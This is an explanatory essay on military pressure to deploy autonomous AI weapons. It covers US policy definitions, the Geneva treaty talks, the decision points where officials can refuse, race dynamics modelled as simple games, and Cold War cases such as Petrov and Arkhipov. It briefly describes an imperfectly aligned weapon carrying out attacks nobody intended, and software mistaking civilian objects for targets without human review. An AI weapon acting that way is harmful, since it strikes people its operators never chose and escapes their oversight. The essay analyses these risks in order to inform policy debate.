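# Military pressure to deploy AI weapons and the officials who refuse to release them

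## What does it mean to release an AI weapon, and who decides?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, has been in service with the US Navy since 1980 and carries out every step from search to firing without operator input. So far, militaries have mostly used such weapons against enemy missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning to change that, because it lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target in a wider range of places.

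Before an AI weapon strikes anything, people have to agree that it may enter service, that a unit may switch it on, and sometimes that it may strike a particular vehicle. Any of them could refuse. Officers and officials have refused before, mostly over nuclear and conventional weapons. How much a refusal can achieve depends a lot on which decision the person was asked to make.

### Weapons, and software that only advises

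The United States sets out its categories in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do, so a fairly simple weapon can count as autonomous while a very sophisticated one may not.

The Israeli Harpy is autonomous in this sense. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that stays in the air until it finds a target to dive into. A crew launches it towards an area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks whatever matches. The crew chooses the area and the category of target, but no person chooses which particular radar it attacks.

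A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The American AGM-88 missile also homes on radar emissions, but its crew fires it at a radar they have already picked out, and the seeker only improves the aim. The directive's definition of a specific group covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Sari points out that if a crew widens the settings so that a homing missile may hit any radar it comes across in a search area, the weapon starts to fall into the autonomous category with no change to the hardware.

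Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but do not fire. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, uses image-recognition software to mark objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. With such systems, a person makes at least one decision before a strike, although in some cases that person may only confirm what the software recommends.

### Why governments disagree about the words

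The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons have no agreed international definition. Delegations have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Much of the argument is about what "identify" and "select" mean. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross took selecting a target to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. Britain suggested in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets that fit its controller's settings but does not select them through its own reasoning. The Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's interpretation but not under Britain's.

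The definition's scope also depends on its conjunctions. A Geneva draft of November 2024 covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. A year later, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), from the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, reads "identify, select, and engage", so a weapon must do all three to qualify. Any future ban will cover only weapons that meet the definition, so a state that owns or wants autonomous weapons has a reason to favour the narrower text.

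The June 2026 draft then excluded cases in which the people planning an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". If "group" could mean every tank in a province, that exclusion would remove most of what the definition covers. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria backed the chair's proposal to add "specific" before "group" as well.

The experts adopted a report with a common description of these weapons on 4 September 2026. Their chair called it a monumental result, while Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether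 it would be legally binding.

Sari thinks the debate should focus on defining which parts of target selection people do and which the machine does, rather than on verbs, because in any realistic autonomous weapon the two share the task. People do part of the selecting when they set the category of target and the area, and the machine does the rest.

### Three decisions under one word

"Release" can mean any of three decisions. Fielding approval allows a type of weapon to enter service. Activation is a commander's decision to switch on a fielded weapon in a given place for a given time. Engagement is the decision to attack a particular target.

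Suppose a contractor offers the US Army a swarm of forty small attack drones. Each carries a camera, a warhead and software that recognises one model of enemy armoured vehicle. After launch, the drones spread out over an area marked on a map, divide the search and dive at whatever matches. Nobody picks the individual targets, so the swarm is an autonomous weapon system.

Three senior officials in Washington must approve fielding: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement because of urgent military need. The officials have perhaps four months to read test reports, a legal review and a training plan, but they know nothing about the place where a unit will use the drones. They can learn that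 the software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle in two trials out of a hundred, but not whether the drones will encounter tractors. Sending a few prototypes to a war also counts as fielding, because the directive defines fielding by operational use, regardless of how the weapons were bought.

**Activation** comes a year later, when a brigade commander hears that enemy vehicles are moving into a river valley. The latest pictures are three hours old, and a liaison officer says most of the villagers have left. The vehicles will probably be gone in forty minutes. The commander draws the box, sets a time limit and has to say yes or no. This commander knows the valley, the enemy and the purpose of the attack far better than anyone in Washington did, but still does not know which vehicles the drones will find. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) likewise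 says that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

That gap has led to a legal dispute over whether people must finish verifying a target before launch. Under the law of armed conflict, those who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. According to Sari, the Red Cross holds that people must complete this check before they launch. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, which nobody has identified at launch. If Sari is right, a commander who approves a launch always leaves some of the checking to the machine.

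**Engagement.** Eleven minutes into the flight, one drone's camera picks up a shape beside a barn. The software scores it as a match and the drone dives. This takes about four seconds, and no person decides anything in that time. The manufacturer could have built the swarm to involve an operator. In a supervised version, the operator watches a screen and can call off an attack if the radio link holds and they notice this one feed out of forty. In a semi-autonomous version, the drone sends its picture back and circles until the operator selects or rejects the vehicle.

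The army can field the swarm as a semi-autonomous weapon without the approval of the three senior officials. If it does, a commander may not use the swarm in autonomous mode until those officials approve.

### In the loop, on the loop, and "appropriate" judgment

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, and "on the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. The human is "out of the loop" when there is no such operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit this last kind of weapon, contrary to a number of news reports.

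The phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous because speakers seldom say which loop they mean. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. When Bloomberg reported this, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official answered that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement about selecting and striking targets is a definite claim about present practice, but the one about a human in the loop would remain true of the invented swarm as long as activation counts as the critical decision.

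Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than requiring a human in the loop. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manually controlling each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service: a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. By that standard, the brigade commander's decision about the valley could be enough, even though nobody looks at the shape beside the barn.

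One reason for writing the rule this way is that a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each interception, so requiring approval would keep the Phalanx from defending the ship. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts that American delegates in Geneva have resisted fixed thresholds, arguing that these could constrain military operations, while insisting that humans keep full responsibility for lethal decisions. Turkey took a similar position in September 2026, telling the meeting that the draft's references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

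The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so an official who thinks forty minutes and three-hour-old pictures are too little has no numerical standard to cite. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

### Six ways of saying no

A formal veto is a power to stop a decision that is written into the rules. Someone who refuses an order has no such power and only declines to do as told, which the law protects in some circumstances and punishes in others. Withholding a certification is narrower, because a tester, lawyer or trainer declines to sign a statement that the process needs without ruling on the weapon as a whole. Delay means putting off the decision without agreeing or refusing. Resignation removes the person and leaves the decision to a successor. An official who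 issues a public warning is trying to bring in people outside the process, such as legislators or voters.

Not all of these are available at every stage.

| | Fielding approval | Activation | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal veto | Any of the three approving officials | Only if the rules give someone a power to block the commander | An operator with a working stop control |
| Refusal of an order | An official whose superior orders a signature | A commander or operator told to switch the weapon on | Only where a person must select the target or fire |
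| Withheld certification | Testers, lawyers, trainers | Whoever must vouch for the crew's training | Only where an operator must confirm the target's identity |
| Delay | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours | Seconds, and only if the weapon waits for a person |
| Resignation | Possible | Seldom quick enough to matter | No |
| Public warning | Possible | Only if the plan is known beforehand | Only afterwards |

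The right-hand column is empty for the fully autonomous version of the swarm. The last person who can refuse is the one who switches it on, and that person decides whether to allow attacks on a category of vehicle anywhere in a valley.

The directive requires each military service to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the weapon within the law of war. A training officer who has watched crews fail to stop a bad attack in exercises can decline to support that certification. Superiors can ask someone else to sign, but they then have to explain why.

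Delay has been the least visible of the six, and the Pentagon has started to make it harder in at least one field, weapons for shooting down drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, any rejection must carry a signed explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. The memorandum does not cover attack drones like the invented swarm, but under rules of this kind an official can no longer stop a weapon by leaving a request unanswered and has to sign a refusal instead.

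Public warnings often come from people outside the chain of command. On 12 June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of Directive 3000.09 risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked for answers within two weeks. DefenseScoop reported the substance of the letter in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A single senator cannot order the Pentagon to keep a safeguard. Gallego could write in time because the public knew about the rewrite, but it would not know about the activation of a weapon in a river valley.

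## Why are armed forces under pressure to deploy AI weapons quickly?

An official who delays an AI weapon has to answer people who think the delay will get soldiers killed or lose a war. Some of their arguments are about the battlefield and others are about rivals, and the war in Ukraine has given both real support.

### What armies hope to gain from speed

Radio jamming is the most concrete battlefield argument for AI weapons. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio, and both armies in Ukraine jam these signals. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to a jammer that protects its target. Many drones in the war therefore carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Typically, the pilot marks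 a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it after the video cuts out. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person still picks the target.

Armies that want more autonomy than this expect jamming to reach further. If the link fails ten kilometres out, before the pilot has found a target, only a drone that can choose its own is useful. This is a good argument for full autonomy, but the war in Ukraine has not settled whether it is needed, because both armies also steer drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft. Jamming does not affect the cable, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

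Attacks can also be too fast or too large for people to handle. Russia has sent several hundred drones at Ukraine in a single night. If forty of them reach one city within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one and approve a shot, that operator can handle only twelve. The city can train more operators, but the attacker can probably add drones more cheaply.

This argument works best for defence against plainly military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) rates the risk of hitting a civilian object as significantly lower when the targets are missiles, tanks, military radars or warships.

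Cost is another source of pressure. Officers talk about the "cost exchange", which compares what one side spends on an attack or defense with the cost of what it destroys. If a drone costs $1,000 and one in fifty destroys a $3 million vehicle, the attacker spends $50,000 per vehicle destroyed, one-sixtieth of the vehicle's cost. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $50,000 drone loses the exchange even if every shot hits. Cheap drones provide most of this advantage without autonomy, but autonomy reduces the number of pilots needed. A remotely piloted drone occupies a trained person for the whole flight, while one person could launch all forty drones in the hypothetical swarm. For Ukraine, which has a far smaller population than Russia, trained people may be scarcer than drones.

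A drone can also go first into a defended position in place of a soldier, so a commander who turns down a working weapon may have to send people instead. Supporters argue that such weapons could spare civilians too. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly accepted that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, but it also warned about escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups. The record so far is not encouraging. According to Mother Jones, a UN report in November attributed more than 80 percent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. Only some of those drones were semi-autonomous, so the count doesn't show whether better software would have spared anyone.

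Competition with rivals adds urgency to the other arguments for deploying AI weapons quickly. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes an analysis by Georgetown University researchers of thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces since 2022. The researchers found prototypes of AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Procurement requests are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has. But the argument holds even if China is not ahead, because units take a long time to learn to fight with a new weapon. An army that starts only after its rival has shown one off may go to war without trained crews.

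### How Washington has turned the argument into deadlines

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the race argument official policy in a memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War, a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend, so an imperfectly aligned weapon could carry out an attack that nobody wanted.

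That instruction applies to the whole department, including chatbots for three million military and civilian staff. A chatbot that drafts a bad supply request does little harm. But Hegseth gave no separate rule for weapons in the unclassified text, and some of the strategy's seven lead projects are closely related to weapons. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, up to and including "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

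Much of the memorandum is about measuring speed. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office must create metrics for "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time, and report them monthly to the deputy secretary. It must also rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Under the memorandum, officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a new board can waive internal requirements that get in the way.

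Hegseth did not ask offices to count wrongly identified targets or near misses, though they could include these under "mission impact", which he also wants measured. A programme manager who spends three more months on testing will look slow in the monthly report, but a manager will still look fine if the drone has never flown over a village, where it might mistake tractors for military vehicles.

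The argument for fielding weapons early is that people learn from using them. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days and updates faster than an enemy can adapt, and software companies have improved their products this way for years. The method works less well for a weapon that nobody watches, because operators report only the faults they notice. In the fully autonomous version of the swarm, no one is watching when a drone dives at a target, so an attack on the wrong object could go unreported.

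The Pentagon applied the same reasoning to the choice of targets when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the Pentagon predicts in a new chapter on the future that fast warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

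The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts hope more AI would help prevent errors, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review, which would give an officer a reason to stop. So an army can adopt AI quickly without using it to strike more quickly, although the January strategy mostly treats the two as one goal.

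Hegseth then announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to drive the work. It is to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memorandum of 30 November. The planning team, called Project Agincourt, had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and has until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers. It must put forward a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should start operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

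The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly "while winning the cost exchange". Unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous, and many of these drones may have remote pilots. Still, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command. An official who withholds an approval in 2028 may have to refuse a four-star officer whose whole job is to get these weapons into use.

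### What the other military powers argue

Russia has opposed new restrictions on autonomous weapons most directly. In September 2026 its delegate told a UN meeting that Russia saw no convincing case for them, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel has long argued in Geneva that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. Israel has used AI most heavily to find targets. Its military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of them between October 2023 and the end of 2025, Mother Jones reports.

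China's position is less clear. It has at times supported some kind of international ban, and in September it told the UN meeting that it favoured continuing to develop rules, but its army kept buying military AI. The Georgetown researchers suggest one motive unrelated to America, which is that automation would let political leaders depend less on commanders they distrust. President Xi Jinping has purged more than half of the army's top officers since 2022. If the researchers are right, American restraint would remove only part of China's reason to hurry.

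Britain tries to hold a middle position. Its defence ministry said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. In Geneva, Britain has asked for rules that are operationally as well as legally sound. British companies nonetheless plan to develop AI drones with battlefield data from Ukraine, according to a headline in *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

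Major military powers also avoid weaker commitments. At a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, 35 of 85 countries signed a joint declaration, and Hiebert lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused.

### A race between two states

Whether it makes sense to deploy quickly depends partly on what the rival does, as a simple game with invented numbers can show. Two equally strong states, A and B, can each field an autonomous weapon early, with testing cut short, or wait until the tests are complete. Neither sees the other's choice in advance.

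If both states wait to field AI weapons, each scores 0. A state that fields them alone gains a lead worth 3. A state that waits while its rival fields them loses 6, which is more than the rival gains, because both states fear defeat more than they want superiority. If both field them, neither gains a lead, and each loses 1 because two fast, poorly tested forces might start a war by accident. A state that fields early also suffers from its own weapon's mistakes, such as friendly fire or dead civilians, which in this example take another 2 off its score. In each cell, A's score comes first.

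| Mistakes cost 2 | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| A fields early | 1, −6 | −3, −3 |

If B waits, A gets 1 by fielding and 0 by waiting. If B fields, A gets −3 by fielding and −6 by waiting. A therefore does better by fielding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both field and get −3, although both would have got 0 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to wait does little to prevent this outcome, because each state would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

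Now let mistakes cost 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Mistakes cost 4 | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| A fields early | −1, −6 | −5, −5 |

A still fields if it expects B to field, since −5 is better than −6. But if it expects B to wait, it prefers to wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, its average score is −6(1 − *p*) from waiting and −*p* − 5(1 − *p*) from fielding, so waiting is better only when *p* is above one half. Two states that would both rather wait will therefore still race if each thinks the other will probably field.

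With these numbers, a state should field its weapon early, whatever its rival does, if the harm from mistakes is less than 3. Between 3 and 5, it should wait only if it trusts its rival to wait too. Above 5, it should wait even if its rival has fielded a weapon, because its own weapon would do it more harm than being behind.

Hegseth's claim that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment could be true in both of the games in the tables. Even in the game where mistakes bring a loss of 4, a state whose rival fields AI weapons loses 6 if it waits and 5 if it fields them too. But both states in that game would be better off if both waited, and each would wait if it trusted the other to do so. The claim is therefore a reason not to wait alone, but it does not rule out an agreement for both to wait.

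The game two real states are in depends first on how often early weapons go wrong, which varies greatly between weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea will seldom encounter a civilian, while the swarm in the river valley may encounter several. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Governments may also give too little weight to these failures, since the people a faulty drone kills are often foreigners whose deaths do the government little harm at home.

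Fielding a new weapon may by itself gain less than its supporters hope, because the lead may not last. In Ukraine, each side has often countered a new drone or jammer within months. Project Agincourt is named after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated armoured French knights, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War.

How much harm a military suffers by deploying AI weapons later than its rival depends on whether there is a war. Ukraine is already fighting an enemy that uses these weapons, so it cannot choose an outcome in which both sides wait. For the United States and China, a six-month delay does most of its damage if war breaks out in those six months or soon after. The delay also does less harm if a state can see its rival field the weapon and catch up quickly. An army can prepare to catch up by building the drones and training crews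 on a semi-autonomous version while the testers finish their work. If the rival deploys first, the army then has drones it can use without letting untested software pick targets.

### Could an agreement slow both sides?

If the rivals are in the first game, a treaty helps only if breaking it carries a penalty. In the second, a treaty could help just by giving each side good reason to expect the other to wait. The UN talks in Geneva have not yet produced either the penalty or the reassurance.

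At the end of August 2026, government experts began their last week of work with a draft whose requirements would have slowed everyone who followed them. Weapons had to be adequately predictable and reliable in how they identify, select and engage targets, and people had to be able to trace and explain what the weapons did. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising the text behind closed doors, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, in which the Indian news agency IANS relays a Washington Post story. They had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a duty to consider ethics and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. If that last requirement meant every individual target, it would have ruled out the fully autonomous version of the swarm.

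Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text also lost its references to traceability, explainability, design and development, and that it now rests only on the law of armed conflict, no longer on international law as a whole. The text still affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply.

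Under the previous December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. On 3 September the chair himself cut the paragraph that dealt with manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might have weakened duties states already have. The United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also records the US delegate's case for further edits. He or she called the remaining work a technical exercise to make sure that the text stated existing law accurately and did not present anything else as law. That is a fair concern for lawyers, but it does not explain why a military would object to a recommendation that its weapons be reliable.

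By then, 70 of the treaty's 128 parties supported negotiations on binding rules, and in October 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for an instrument, according to Anews. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly done so.

When the members met in November, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. The delegates announced their compromise, the two-year mandate for the experts, at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The conference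 president said the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that binding rules were still possible. If both timetables hold, Autonomous Warfare Command will have operated for about a year by the time the experts finish.

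The majority could write a treaty somewhere else, as the countries that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it, judging it too dangerous to go without mines next to Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shame some governments and restrain some suppliers, but it would give the United States little reason to expect restraint from China or Russia.

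Smaller steps might do more to build trust between rivals. In September the US delegate suggested that states build confidence by voluntarily telling each other how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges take little effort, but a rival's description of its own software is hard to check. Turkey has already said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Inspectors under nuclear arms treaties could count missiles, but opening one of the forty drones would not show an inspector whether its software waited for an operator, because the camera and warhead would be the same either way.

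## Have individuals stopped a catastrophic military action before?

When rivals cannot check each other's restraint, a lot depends on how people in each armed force respond to an alarm or a dangerous order. Four officers are usually cited as examples of people who did the right thing. Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet missile warning in 1983, and Leonard Perroots advised against responding to a Soviet alert a few weeks later. Vasily Arkhipov calmed a submarine captain in 1962, and Michael Jackson refused to block a runway in Kosovo in 1999. Only Jackson is certain to have refused a direct order, and nobody can show that any of the four prevented a war.

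### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The bunker was the command centre for Oko, a new network of satellites that watched for American launches, and Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer. The false alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet agents abroad had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack.

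Petrov's job was to watch the satellite data and report any attack up the chain of command. He had no missiles under his control. He decided the alarm was false. In some accounts he telephoned his superiors to say so, while in others he held the warning back and waited. No missiles arrived. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

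Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning to be a false alarm. He had been trained to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The system was new and he did not fully trust it, and the warning had passed through 30 layers of checks suspiciously fast. Ground radar also showed nothing, but it could not see over the horizon and would have missed real missiles early in their flight. He said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

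A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the size of the apparent attack mattered. Suppose that on any night that autumn the chance of a real attack was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm was then ten times as likely to be false as real, which leaves a 9 percent chance that missiles were coming. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in fifty would start that way. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 25, to 250 to 1, and the chance of a real attack falls below 0.5 percent. Petrov's belief that a real American attack would be large came from his training, so a fault in the satellites could not affect it.

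Whether Petrov disobeyed depends on what his instructions required. He said his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have followed the instructions and reported a launch. If the duty officer had to report whatever the computer showed, Petrov broke the rules. But there is little point in putting an engineer between the computer and the generals if he cannot use his judgment. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence forces and was the first to hear Petrov's report, later said that Petrov's "correct actions" had been duly noted. Nobody had ordered Petrov to confirm an attack, so he did not defy a superior, though he may have broken procedure.

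Petrov's report alone would almost certainly not have led to a launch. Pavel Podvig, a scholar of Russian nuclear forces, counts at least three levels of assessment and decision above Petrov's command centre, and thinks the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear explosions on its territory. Russia's mission to the United Nations, which unlike Podvig had an interest in making the old system look safe, said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons needed confirmation from several systems. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was more worried, arguing that leaders who already expected an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if told that one had begun. His argument is a good reason to think a wrong report would have been dangerous, but the people above Petrov would still have had to make the same mistake.

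American officers had dismissed a larger false alarm in November 1979, when a training scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers. They checked the satellites and radar stations directly and found no sign of an attack. None of them became as famous as Petrov, partly because several people shared the checking, which was a normal part of their work.

Petrov's superiors questioned him hard, praised him, and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the war diary during the alarm. He said he'd had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. By his account, he got no reward because rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had built the system. The army moved him to a less sensitive post, and he left in 1984 to work for the institute that had developed Oko. Votintsev made the incident public in the 1990s, and foreign organisations gave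 Petrov several prizes. Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, told Meduza in *Closer now than ever* (2024) that he still considers the evidence somewhat unreliable. A superior's testimony supports the false alarm, but Petrov is the main source for his own reasoning.

### Perroots and the alert that nobody answered

Six weeks after the Petrov incident, NATO staffs in western Europe held an exercise, Able Archer 83, in which they practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the orders. They moved no missiles, but Soviet planners had long worried that an exercise might hide preparations for a real attack, and during this one parts of the Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

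Perroots, then a major general, was the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe. In a January 1989 letter, he recalled that his commander, General Billy Minter, had asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert in response. Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify it and that they should keep watching. The decision was Minter's, and he took the advice, but he or their superiors in NATO could have rejected it.

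Raising the American alert level would have been safer if a Soviet attack was coming. But if the Soviet units were only reacting to the exercise, a higher alert would have seemed to confirm their fears, and they might have escalated further. Perroots did not know how far they had already gone. In the weeks after the exercise, he received reports that Soviet air units had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Had he known this at the time, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

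So his good decision rested partly on ignorance. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the White House on intelligence, called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990, declassified in 2015). The board found that the officers had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened the Soviet leadership might be.

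Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were frightened. The advisory board thought that some of them probably feared a real attack. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Eastern bloc archives that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during Able Archer and that later accounts have exaggerated the danger. If Miles is right, a higher American alert might have caused little more than some tense days. Perroots's advice was sensible in either case, because keeping watch carried little risk and left Minter free to raise the alert later.

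Perroots became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. He wrote his letter as he was leaving the service because he thought the intelligence agencies had not taken the episode seriously enough. The State Department published the letter in 2021.

### What happened aboard B-59?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American warships trapped a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain wanted to fire but needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Arkhipov, refused. Most details of this version are disputed. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* presents it as the way the story is usually told and warns that the exact details are controversial.

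The submarine, B-59, was one of four that left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) gives the warhead's yield as 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The American crews hunting the submarines did not know about these weapons. On 27 October, aircraft and destroyers from the carrier Randolph's group found B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface.

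The best-known testimony comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team aboard. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C, nearly flat batteries and men fainting one after another. After about four hours, a much stronger explosion shook the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had been unable to reach Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to get it ready and shouted that the war might already have started. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

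In Orlov's account, Savitsky lost his temper, talked to two colleagues and reversed his own order. Orlov describes no vote or refusal. Arkhipov may have persuaded Savitsky, but Orlov does not report what Arkhipov said.

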